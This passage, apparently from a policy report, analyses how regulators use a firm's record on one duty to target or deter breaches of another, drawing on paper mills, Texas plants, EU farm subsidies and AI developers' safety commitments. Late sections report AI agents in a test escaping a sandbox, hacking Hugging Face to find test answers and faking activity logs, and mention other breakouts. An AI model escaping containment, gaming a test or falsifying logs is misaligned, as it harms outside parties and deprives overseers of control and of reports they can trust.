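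Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the findings leaves part of this problem in place, because AI developers will still hire their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. The state could assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their work, as in Gujarat. Repeating a document check would be simple, but repeating a judgement about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would be harder, because two honest auditors could disagree and would have no physical measurement to repeat, as they would with emissions from a chimney.

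## How regulators use one record when enforcing another duty

A regulator that enforces air rules can use a mill's water record in two ways. It can quietly send inspectors to the mills with bad water records, because those mills are more likely to be breaking the air rules too. Or it can announce that any mill caught breaking the water rules will face more air inspections, which gives every mill another reason to obey them.

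A regulator can use a firm's record on one duty to predict its compliance with another only if the two are correlated, and this works best when firms don't know the regulator is doing it. Using the record as an incentive to comply can work even if the two are unrelated, but firms have to know about the incentive and care about it.

### Predicting a breach

The estimates for American paper mills give a rough idea of what prediction is worth. Mills in Gray and Shadbegian's study complied with the air rules 76% of the time, and the gap in air compliance between the best and worst water records was 11.3 percentage points. (This is the water coefficient, 0.618, times 0.1824, the slope of the logistic curve at average compliance.) The average mill broke its water permit in 16% of years, which puts it 16% of the way from the best record to the worst, so expected air compliance is

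76% + 0.16 × 11.3 = 77.8% for a mill that never breaks its water permit

77.8% − 11.3 = 66.5% for a mill that always does

| 100 air inspections at | Mills in violation | Mills in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mills that never broke their water permit | 22 | 78 |
| Mills picked at random | 24 | 76 |
| Mills that broke it every year | 33 | 67 |

Inspectors who visit the mills with the worst water records find 50% more violations than those who visit the mills with the best, and nine more per 100 visits than if they picked mills at random. But two-thirds of their visits are to mills that comply. They would also soon run out of such mills to visit, because if the average mill broke its permit in 16% of years, at most about 19 of the 116 mills can have broken it every year.

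The calculation approximates a curve with a straight line (the curve itself gives 35% instead of 33%) and assumes that the mills are average in every other way and that inspectors miss nothing. The water coefficient is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from 7% more violations at the worst mills to more than twice as many.

Adding a second record improves the prediction. By the same regression, a mill with the worst possible record on both water and workplace safety would break the air rules about 51% of the time, compared with 21% for a mill with the best record on both. Few mills are likely to have had the worst record on both.

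The ratio of one and a half won't carry over to other pairs of duties, even pairs with the same odds ratio of 1.9. If 2% of firms with a clean record on one duty break the other, the rate among firms with a bad record is 3.6%. That is nearly double, but 96 of 100 inspections of firms with bad records would still find no breach. If 80% of firms with clean records break the other duty, the rate among firms with bad records is only 88%, so the record hardly matters. Some pairs have no link, or a negative one, as the driving-hours and speeding rules may have had after trucks got electronic logs.

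### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms obeyed environmental rules that regulators rarely enforced. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) repeats one of his examples. In an average year, Connecticut recorded about 800 violations and imposed 21 penalties averaging $221, or less than $6 per known violation.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group by the result of their last inspection. A firm caught breaking the rule in the lenient group pays nothing but moves to the strict group. There, a violation brings the maximum fine, and a clean inspection returns the firm to the lenient group. A firm in the strict group therefore complies if

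c < p₂F + δp₂D

where c and F are the yearly cost of complying and the fine, as before, p₂ is the chance of an inspection in the strict group, and δ is the weight the firm gives to next year's costs relative to this year's. D is how much worse off a firm is in the strict group than in the lenient one, counting all future years. For a firm that complies only when it is in the strict group,

D = c / [1 − δ(1 − p₁ − p₂)]

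where p₁ is the chance of an inspection in the lenient group.

A firm with a compliance cost of 15 would not comply just to avoid a single fine if the maximum fine is 10. If the regulator inspects 10% of the lenient group and 50% of the strict group each year, and δ is 0.9, then D is 23.4 and the right-hand side of the condition is 5 + 10.5 = 15.5, just above the firm's compliance cost. The firm spends a sixth of its years in the strict group, complies in all of those years and never pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 1.7 and the firm would never comply.

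The firm complies only if inspections in the lenient group are rare enough. If the regulator doubled the inspection rate there to 20%, returning to the group would be worth less to the firm, the right-hand side would fall to 14.2, and the firm would stop complying altogether.

The model has only one duty, but a regulator could also move firms to the strict group for breaking a second one. Suppose a missed filing carries no fine but has a 10% chance of putting the firm in the strict group. Missing a filing then costs the firm about 2 (0.1 × 0.9 × 23.4), so it will file if filing costs less. The firm has this incentive even if filing and pollution are unrelated.

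But the scheme makes the record a bad predictor, because in this example the firm with the good record breaks the rule while the firm with the bad record obeys it. Among real firms the reversal would be only partial, since their costs differ and some would comply in either group. Still, a regulator that rewards good records with leniency should expect some firms to comply less once they have earned it.

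Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derived a cheaper version of the scheme in which firms enter the strict group at random, regardless of past violations, and leave only after a clean inspection.

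Evidence from actual enforcement is less encouraging. Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007), in *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, studied American companies with water permits. Regulators inspected and punished the companies with the worst records more often, but this had little effect on whether they offended again. (Much of what inspectors did never reached the federal database, so the study could have missed a real effect. In the same project's survey, managers' decisions did respond to the threat of legal sanctions.)

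### Lighter inspection for good records in Texas

The best data on rewarding good records come from Texas, where one agency enforces both federal water and hazardous-waste rules. It scores each plant on five years of violations under both laws, and gives each owner a weighted average of its plants' scores. A score of zero means a clean record. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) covers 7,379 plants from 2012 to 2020.

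The agency had a 28% chance of inspecting an average plant with a clean record in a given year. That chance was 44% if the plant and its owner both had scores in the worst 1%. The owner's score also had a small effect on the fine. The best owners got a 10% discount, and the worst paid a 10% surcharge.

The correlation between a plant's violations per inspection and those at its owner's other plants was 0.50, far above the correlations of about 0.1 between different duties at a single paper mill. The owner may have mattered so much because most of the Texas violations were failures of procedure, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly, which a firm prevents through constant attention rather than by buying equipment.

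Leisten and Vreugdenhil then modeled how owners respond to the scores and simulated enough extra inspections to raise the average plant's chance of a visit by 10 percentage points. For owners with several plants, they compared the harm from violations when the agency used the scores to assign the extra inspections with the harm when it ignored them.

| Extra inspections follow | Reduction in harm | Part due to better targeting | Part due to deterrence |
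|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's own score | 55.3% | 9.6% | 45.7% |
| The owner's score | 76.2% | 8.7% | 67.5% |

Using the owner's score did not improve targeting. Its whole advantage came from deterrence, because owners take more care at every plant when they know that a violation at one will bring inspectors to all of them. In Texas, at least, the incentive was several times as valuable as the prediction.

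These results come from simulations that assume owners understand the scores and the agency sticks to its policy. The deterrence estimate is based on evidence that plants had fewer violations when higher scores made inspection more likely. Luck would produce some of that pattern, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one. The simulation can allow for this only if the model describes the plants correctly.

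The study also links plants to each other rather than one duty to another. Its scores pool water and waste violations, so it can't show whether a water violation predicts a waste violation, or whether fear of waste inspections improves compliance with the water rules.

Lighter inspection also makes a clean record gradually less informative. If a plant has a 28% chance of being inspected each year, independently of earlier years, it has a 19% chance of going five years without an inspection. The agency drops violations from the score after five years, so about a fifth of such plants could have a perfect score because nobody had inspected them in that time.

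### Trading one duty for another

Regulators can also enforce one duty less strictly to get compliance with another. *Bartering Rationality in Regulation* describes an agency's basic bargaining chip as its ability to refrain from using its full authority. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) models such a bargain, in which the regulator ignores a firm's breach of one duty if the firm complies with the other. The agreement may be tacit.

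Heyes describes a firm that must spend 15 to comply with each of two duties, with a maximum penalty of 10 for breaking either. Even if the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. Under the deal, it spends 15 to comply with one duty and pays no penalty for ignoring the other, so it saves 5 and complies with one duty instead of neither. But the regulator usually can't see a firm's costs, so it may offer the deal to firms that would have complied with both duties anyway.

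| Cost of each duty | Duties kept without a deal | Duties kept with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | None | One |
| 6 and 8 | Both | One |
| 6 and 15 | One | One |
| 25 and 25 | None | None |

Forgiving a firm's violation of one duty if it complies with another makes sense only for a regulator with weak penalties. The deal raises compliance when the cheaper duty costs more than one penalty but less than two, because the firm would otherwise comply with neither. It lowers compliance when both duties cost less than one penalty, because the firm would otherwise comply with both. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40 and are unrelated across the two duties. With a penalty of 10 per violation, offering every firm the deal raises compliance from 25% of duties to 37.5%. With a penalty of 20 it makes no difference, and with a penalty of 30 it cuts compliance from 75% to 50%.

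The deal also produces selective compliance by design. With a penalty of 10, three-quarters of the firms in this example accept it and comply with exactly one duty. The correlation between compliance with the two duties is −0.6, although their costs are unrelated. A researcher might conclude that firms neglect one duty because they spent their money on the other, when the regulator has agreed to the neglect.

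The firm will choose to comply with whichever duty is cheaper, which may not be the one that protects people most. Several American environmental laws also let private citizens sue polluters. This normally improves compliance, but it would reduce it under such a deal if a citizens' group won a penalty for the breach that the regulator promised to ignore. If that penalty were 10, the firm in Heyes's example would pay 25 under the deal and 20 without it, so it would have no reason to comply with either duty.

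It is hard to establish whether regulators behave this way. Heyes and Rickman argue that an agency that rarely punishes known violations may be bargaining, and is not necessarily lenient or under industry's influence. But an agency that is short of staff or too close to the industry would also leave violations unpunished. To show that an agency was bargaining, a researcher would need to find that its tolerance of one breach depended on the firm's compliance elsewhere.

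### Farm payments

The European Union penalises farmers who break rules on the environment, food safety, animal welfare or land care by reducing their subsidies. Many of these rules are laws that apply to all farmers, whether or not they receive a subsidy. The EU used to call this system cross-compliance and now calls it conditionality. In 2015 it covered 7.5 million farmers and about €47 billion in payments, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Making cross-compliance more effective and achieving simplification remains challenging* (2016).

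The share of inspected farmers who had broken at least one rule rose from 21% in 2011 to 29% in 2015. Member states picked some of these farmers at random and others because they seemed risky, so the figures don't describe all farmers. In the auditors' own random samples for the main subsidy fund, the share rose from 14% in 2011 to 27% in 2014. But for that fund, the auditors did not test the rules on identifying animals until 2013, which probably explains part of the increase.

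The penalties were small. Payment reductions for 2014 came to €67.5 million, and inspectors found about 70,000 breaches that year, or a little under €1,000 per breach. In 2015 member states checked 2.3% of farmers. Together, these figures give a rough expected loss of about €20 a year for a farmer who broke a rule, compared with an average payment of around €6,300. That loss may be less than the cost of complying, for example by putting up a fence.

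Larger reductions might not have solved the problem, however. The agencies that pay the subsidies and the bodies that advise farmers told the auditors that breaches happened mainly because the rules were too complicated. A full inspection in Northern Ireland covered 249 points. Inspectors had to check every requirement for which a farm had been selected, and the law did not let them adjust how often they checked each requirement to how likely a breach was. The scheme therefore linked the penalties for different duties but made little use of a farm's record on one duty to predict its record on another.

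Nobody knows how much difference cross-compliance made. The Commission tracked the share of payments that the rules covered and whether the public approved of reducing those payments, but neither measures what farmers did. The auditors concluded that the Commission could not properly assess whether cross-compliance worked.

The EU has since narrowed the system by exempting small farmers, who run most of the EU's farms but a limited share of its land (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025). The legislators judged that checking them cost too much for the benefit. The Council finished adopting the change in December 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025).

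The regulation also treats certified organic farms as meeting six of the land standards. For most of the six, this is because organic rules already require similar practices. For the standard on water pollution, the regulation also cites a prediction that organic farmers are less likely to harm water quality. Overlap between the rules is a safer basis for skipping a check than a general belief that organic farmers are careful, because it depends only on the farm following the organic rules.

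### Sharing records

Texas could combine water and waste violations because one agency enforced both laws and knew who owned each plant. Regulators often have neither advantage. In two other American states, the inspectors interviewed for the study by Simpson and colleagues mostly specialised in air, water or solid waste. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's environment department, which is responsible for the law on nitrate pollution, never received the results of farm inspections under that law. The agriculture department had them but used them mainly to check that member states were handling the money properly. (The 2025 changes include a rule to reduce repeated inspections by different authorities, according to FreshPlaza's *EU moves to simplify Common Agricultural Policy rules* (2025).)

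The Texas simulation gives some idea of what regulators lose by not sharing records. Among owners with several plants, following the owner's score instead of the plant's reduced harm by a further 21 percentage points. Leisten and Vreugdenhil suggest that Texas could do better still by counting an owner's violations in other states, which its scores leave out.

When agencies share compliance records, they also share the mistakes in them. Heyes points out that agencies usually list a firm as compliant until someone proves otherwise, and cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were. An air inspector who knows the local plants may discount such a listing, but a safety inspector who receives it in a database may trust it. Shared records are therefore much more useful if they include the date and scope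 of each inspection, so that other agencies can tell whether a plant passed or was never checked.

### Cleaning up only the watched record

Once firms know that a bad record on one duty brings inspections for another, they may improve that record without changing anything else. Firms that are violating the second duty have the strongest reason to do this. Suppose a regulator starts from the paper-mill rates and announces that it will choose mills for air inspections by their water records. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 mills with bad water records then clean up their water, including 24 of the 33 that are breaking the air rules.

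| Water record | Mills before | Breaking air rules | Mills after | Breaking air rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 22 (22%) | 160 | 46 (29%) |
| Bad | 100 | 33 (33%) | 40 | 9 (23%) |

The water is cleaner, but the same 55 mills are still breaking the air rules. A regulator that kept using water records to choose mills for air inspections would now pick the wrong ones.

Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes describes plants that set up "sanitized areas", clean sections that do no useful work but make an inspector less likely to pick a dirty one. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections lead firms to spend more on such tricks and can increase pollution, while more thorough inspections lead them to spend less. Regulators may therefore do better with fewer, more thorough inspections.

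Leisten and Vreugdenhil tested whether plant owners in Texas use what they learn about what inspectors check at one plant to hide violations at others. They looked at owners whose plants were in different regions, and so had different inspectors, and found no sign of this. But the Texas score pools compliance with two laws, which leaves owners less room to clean up one record and neglect the other, so the result is weak evidence about schemes that cover only one duty.

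A regulator can check whether good water records still predict compliance with the air rules by choosing some of its air inspections at random. In the example, if it visited 50 randomly chosen mills with good water records, it would find about 14 breaking the air rules, instead of the 11 expected from the old rate. One such result could be chance, but if the excess continued in later samples, the regulator would know that the water record was no longer a reliable guide.

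## What AI developers' records show

The laws on frontier AI are too new to have produced compliance records like those for paper mills or trucking companies. But AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have scored how well they keep them. The scores are usefully arranged in a table, with a row for each company and a column for each promise. Their main weakness is that they mostly measure what companies publish about themselves.

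### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models and protecting model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

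The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned the point only if its own documents, not leaks or news reports, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

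A score of zero can mean that a company didn't do something or that it did it without disclosing it, so a low score doesn't prove that the company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and publishing how they protect their model weights could help thieves.

The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Scores for individual commitments varied just as widely.

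| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share safety information with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Test models by attacking them (*red-teaming*) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
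| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. The high average for watermarking is misleading because many of the fourteen companies that received full marks had no models that produce audio or images, and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Giving full marks for a duty that doesn't apply distorts a comparison in the same way as recording zero violations of a rule that nobody could have broken.

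### Which scores rise together

Each company's scores, unlike these averages, can show whether the same companies do well on every commitment. The correlations below come from Wang and colleagues' published company-by-commitment table, and the intervals are approximate.

| Pair of commitments | Correlation across 16 companies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and information sharing | 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
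| Information sharing and rewards for reporting flaws | 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| Red-teaming and public reporting | 0.65 | 0.23 to 0.87 |
| Red-teaming and weight security | 0.33 | −0.20 to 0.71 |
| Red-teaming and society's greatest challenges | 0.14 | −0.38 to 0.60 |

Most of these correlations are much higher than the 0.1 or so between different duties at paper mills, but they come from only 16 companies. With so few, even a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.80.

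The correlation between red-teaming and weight security depends heavily on one company, Palantir. Wang and colleagues name it among the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, but their table gives it full marks, which would raise the average weight-security score from 17% to 23%. The correlation is 0.33 if Palantir gets full marks and 0.65 if it gets zero.

Much of the link between red-teaming and information sharing comes from six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership was also the main way to earn one of the four points for information sharing, so the scoring itself creates part of the link.

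Among the ten companies outside the forum, the correlation between red-teaming and information sharing is exactly zero. Among the six members it is 0.87, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on both than the other four, which all had the same information-sharing score. So a regulator who already knows which companies belong to the forum learns very little about their red-teaming from their information-sharing scores, except that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead.

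Publishing habits alone could also produce correlations of this size. Suppose every company has a 50% chance of following each practice, regardless of which others it follows. Half the companies publish evidence of 90% of the practices they follow, and the rest publish evidence of 10%. The open companies will average about 45% on each commitment and the secretive ones about 5%. If two commitments have three indicators each, as red-teaming and weight security do, their scores will have a correlation of about 0.45 even though the practices are unrelated. The true link between testing and security could therefore be close to zero, whichever of Palantir's scores is used.

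### Grades from experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but draws on more than their own documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, four of which are shown here.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
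|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

Converting the grades to numbers on the usual American scale gives a correlation of 0.95 between safety frameworks and risk assessment, and of 0.70 between safety frameworks and current harms (interval 0.07 to 0.93).

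The three leading companies do well in every area, and they account for nearly all of the correlation between safety frameworks and current harms. Among the other six companies, the correlation is only 0.12. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, yet they got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have each published one.

Current harms differs from the other areas because four of its nine indicators are benchmarks that test the models' behaviour directly, so a company can't improve those results by writing a better document. The grades for frameworks and risk assessment depend much more on what a company discloses. The same experts graded both of these areas, so a good impression of a company in one may have raised its grade in the other.

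The institute surveyed the companies to fill gaps in the public evidence. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that five answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering could help a company in several areas at once, since the questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing and safety teams. It was also one of the indicators for information sharing. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models. Its models are open, so users can download and modify them.

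Meta's treatment of whistleblowers shows how a written policy can differ from practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Open about one thing, silent about another

AI companies that disclose one kind of information often withhold another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. Every company disclosed which uses it permits and prohibits, but on average they earned only 25% of the points for data on how people use the models and 29% for information on the models' impact.

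Companies differed most in how much they disclosed about building their models. In every large group of indicators on this subject, at least one company scored zero while another scored 90%. Copyright lawsuits are one reason, because a company that lists its training data may help the people suing it. This legal risk has little to do with how well a company manages safety, so secrecy about training data is weak evidence that the company also hides its test results.

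IBM scored 80% on impact and 100% on usage data. Yet Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence of red-teaming at IBM, and gave it a zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. IBM may have changed in the year between the two studies. It may also disclose what its business customers ask for, which need not include results of attacks on its models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Some of the decline may come from a change in scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators that year, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and received a lower score.

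Stanford HAI also describes research in which improving a model's privacy protection made it less fair, and making it safer made it less accurate. A developer with duties on both privacy and fairness could therefore face a technical conflict between them. In that case, k in the two-duty model would be positive even at a company with plenty of money and staff.

### Choosing which duties to accept

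Companies' decisions on the EU's voluntary code of practice are also a poor guide to their other safety work. The table compares the signatures in Soares's list with the experts' grades for safety frameworks. (The list gives xAI under the name of its platform, X.)

| Company | EU code of practice | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed all | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed all | C+ |
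| Google DeepMind | Signed all, through Google | C |
| Meta | Did not sign | C- |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | D |
| Mistral | Signed all | F |

Mistral accepted every chapter of the code but had not published a full safety framework when the experts graded it. Meta refused to sign the code but had published a framework that explained in fair detail how it identifies risks. A regulator that used signatures to decide which of the two to inspect first would have chosen Meta.

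The chapter xAI did sign covers a subject where the experts found some of its worst failings. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing the model. Signing requires little at first, and a company may sign because it intends to improve.

xAI has also resisted a duty to disclose its training data. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires this, and argued that training data sets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This fits its partial signature, since the code's other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Going to court is not a violation, and a company may object to one duty on grounds that don't apply to its others.

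Companies can also weaken a promise after making it. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model neared certain dangerous capabilities. Some now say whether they pause would depend on what competitors do. These four companies had the highest overall grades, so a good grade did not predict that a company would keep this promise.

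SB 53 allows a developer to relax its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. A developer that does so before releasing a risky model may therefore comply with its duty to follow the framework, while one that misses a step in a stricter framework violates that duty. If several companies weaken their frameworks, their recorded compliance could improve without any change in how they work.

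### The first public dispute under SB 53

Nearly all of the best-known American developers have already published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded theirs as the American and European deadlines approached, though the Future of Life Institute noted that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Because all five companies meet the duty to publish, a regulator can't use compliance with that duty to tell them apart.

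Whether developers follow their frameworks is much harder to establish. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

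*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and said its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

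The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already led the world in completing tasks without help. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI complied selectively, publishing its framework and a safety report on the model but breaking the duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI is right, it met all three duties. The disagreement is about how to read one passage, so even an inspector with access to the company might not settle it.

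Outsiders could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published a risk category, described its safeguards and announced that the model had reached that category. They would have struggled to make a similar case against xAI, whose framework didn't connect its thresholds to release decisions.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from trying. The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

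Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena, who use the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The clause on deceptive models came closest to applying, because an outside review found that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack rather than deceive, so a stricter official might have asked for a report if they thought the deception had materially raised catastrophic risk.

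Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI did not have to file a report, so its compliance with this duty should be recorded as "does not apply" rather than "kept". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and those did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

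The companies that have disclosed these incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, came first, second and fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Disclosed incidents alone can't show that companies with better safety grades lose control of their models more often, because companies that monitor their models poorly or keep incidents to themselves would appear to have none. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The pattern could still be partly real, because more capable models may be better at escaping.

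### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how carefully it supervised its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

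The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI said that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. In September it had also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

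If the state proves its case, one company will have failed both to control dangerous tests and to give information. We would expect this from the self-reporting decision, since a company with many incidents has more to lose from a full answer. But the Attorney General sought information because of the attack. Nobody has sent similar subpoenas to a comparable company without a known incident, so we can't tell from this case whether such a company would have been more open.

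OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight other states, which say that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. The company denies neglecting safety and says that it has built protections for children into the product. The range of allegations might reflect a general disregard for rules, or it might equally reflect the attention OpenAI attracts as one of the best-known AI companies, much as a large trucking fleet collects more violations than a small one.

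Enforcement in Europe has produced even less evidence about compliance. The answers to the AI Office's first requests for information could eventually show whether the same companies have problems with both safety and copyright, but a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

### Framework and incident reports

Because there are so few records, any explanation of how AI developers' duties are linked must be inferred from other industries and a few cases.

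The difference in detection probably matters most when comparing publishing a framework with reporting incidents. Suppose that 5% of developers fail to publish a framework and 40% fail to report an incident. Even if every developer without a framework also failed to report an incident, the correlation between the two failures (phi) could be no higher than 0.28. A regulator that looked only for missing frameworks would find at most one in eight of the developers that fail to report incidents.

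Poor monitoring could improve a company's record on incident reports, because California's deadline applies only to incidents the developer has discovered. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents. One detects nine and reports eight, while the other detects two and reports both. The first has broken the reporting duty once and the second has not broken it at all, even though the first reported six more incidents.

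The content of a framework may be more useful than its existence. A company that describes exactly how it monitors its models, and lets outsiders check, is more likely to discover its incidents, but it still has to decide whether to report them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already made the breach public, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than if the agents had stayed inside its own network.

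### Model testing and weight security

Differences between companies in model testing and weight security probably have a common cause. Both practices are expensive and need scarce specialists, so a company with money and serious managers is more likely to do both. Wang and colleagues consistently reported some evidence of weight security at five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all five also had some evidence of red-teaming.

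Only half of the ten companies with evidence of red-teaming also had evidence of weight security. Cohere, Meta, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI had none. Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. Meta, for example, was giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect. A company may also disclose its testing but not its security measures. Still, good security seems to predict testing better than the reverse.

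The two duties may compete within one company. Security engineers and test teams can both be short of time just before a release, and a realistic test can itself create a security risk. OpenAI removed its models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability accurately, and the test environment then failed to contain them. Unless the company also improved containment, more testing could have made such an escape more likely, which would make k positive.

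A regulator could use poor testing as one reason to inspect a developer's security, because a company may lack the money or the will for both. But the regulator should not assume that ordering more tests will improve security.

### Audit and public summary

Illinois law requires developers to have an audit and publish a summary of the auditor's report. Developers that skip the audit will have no genuine summary to publish, and most of those that are audited will probably publish something. Compliance with the two duties should therefore correlate closely, whether or not the companies are safe.

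Control over the audit probably matters more to the summary's value. For example, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out a voluntary outside review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

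The review showed much of what the agents had done, but it left out much of what a regulator would want to know about the company. An accurate summary of such a review would leave out the same information. Illinois law will give auditors a wider task, so a developer will have less room to narrow the questions, but the developer will still write the summary.

The state could check for selective summaries by comparing a random sample of them with the auditors' full reports. If developers with bad audits published vaguer summaries than developers with good audits, the summaries would be least informative about the companies that most needed attention. Checking only whether each developer had published on time would not reveal this.
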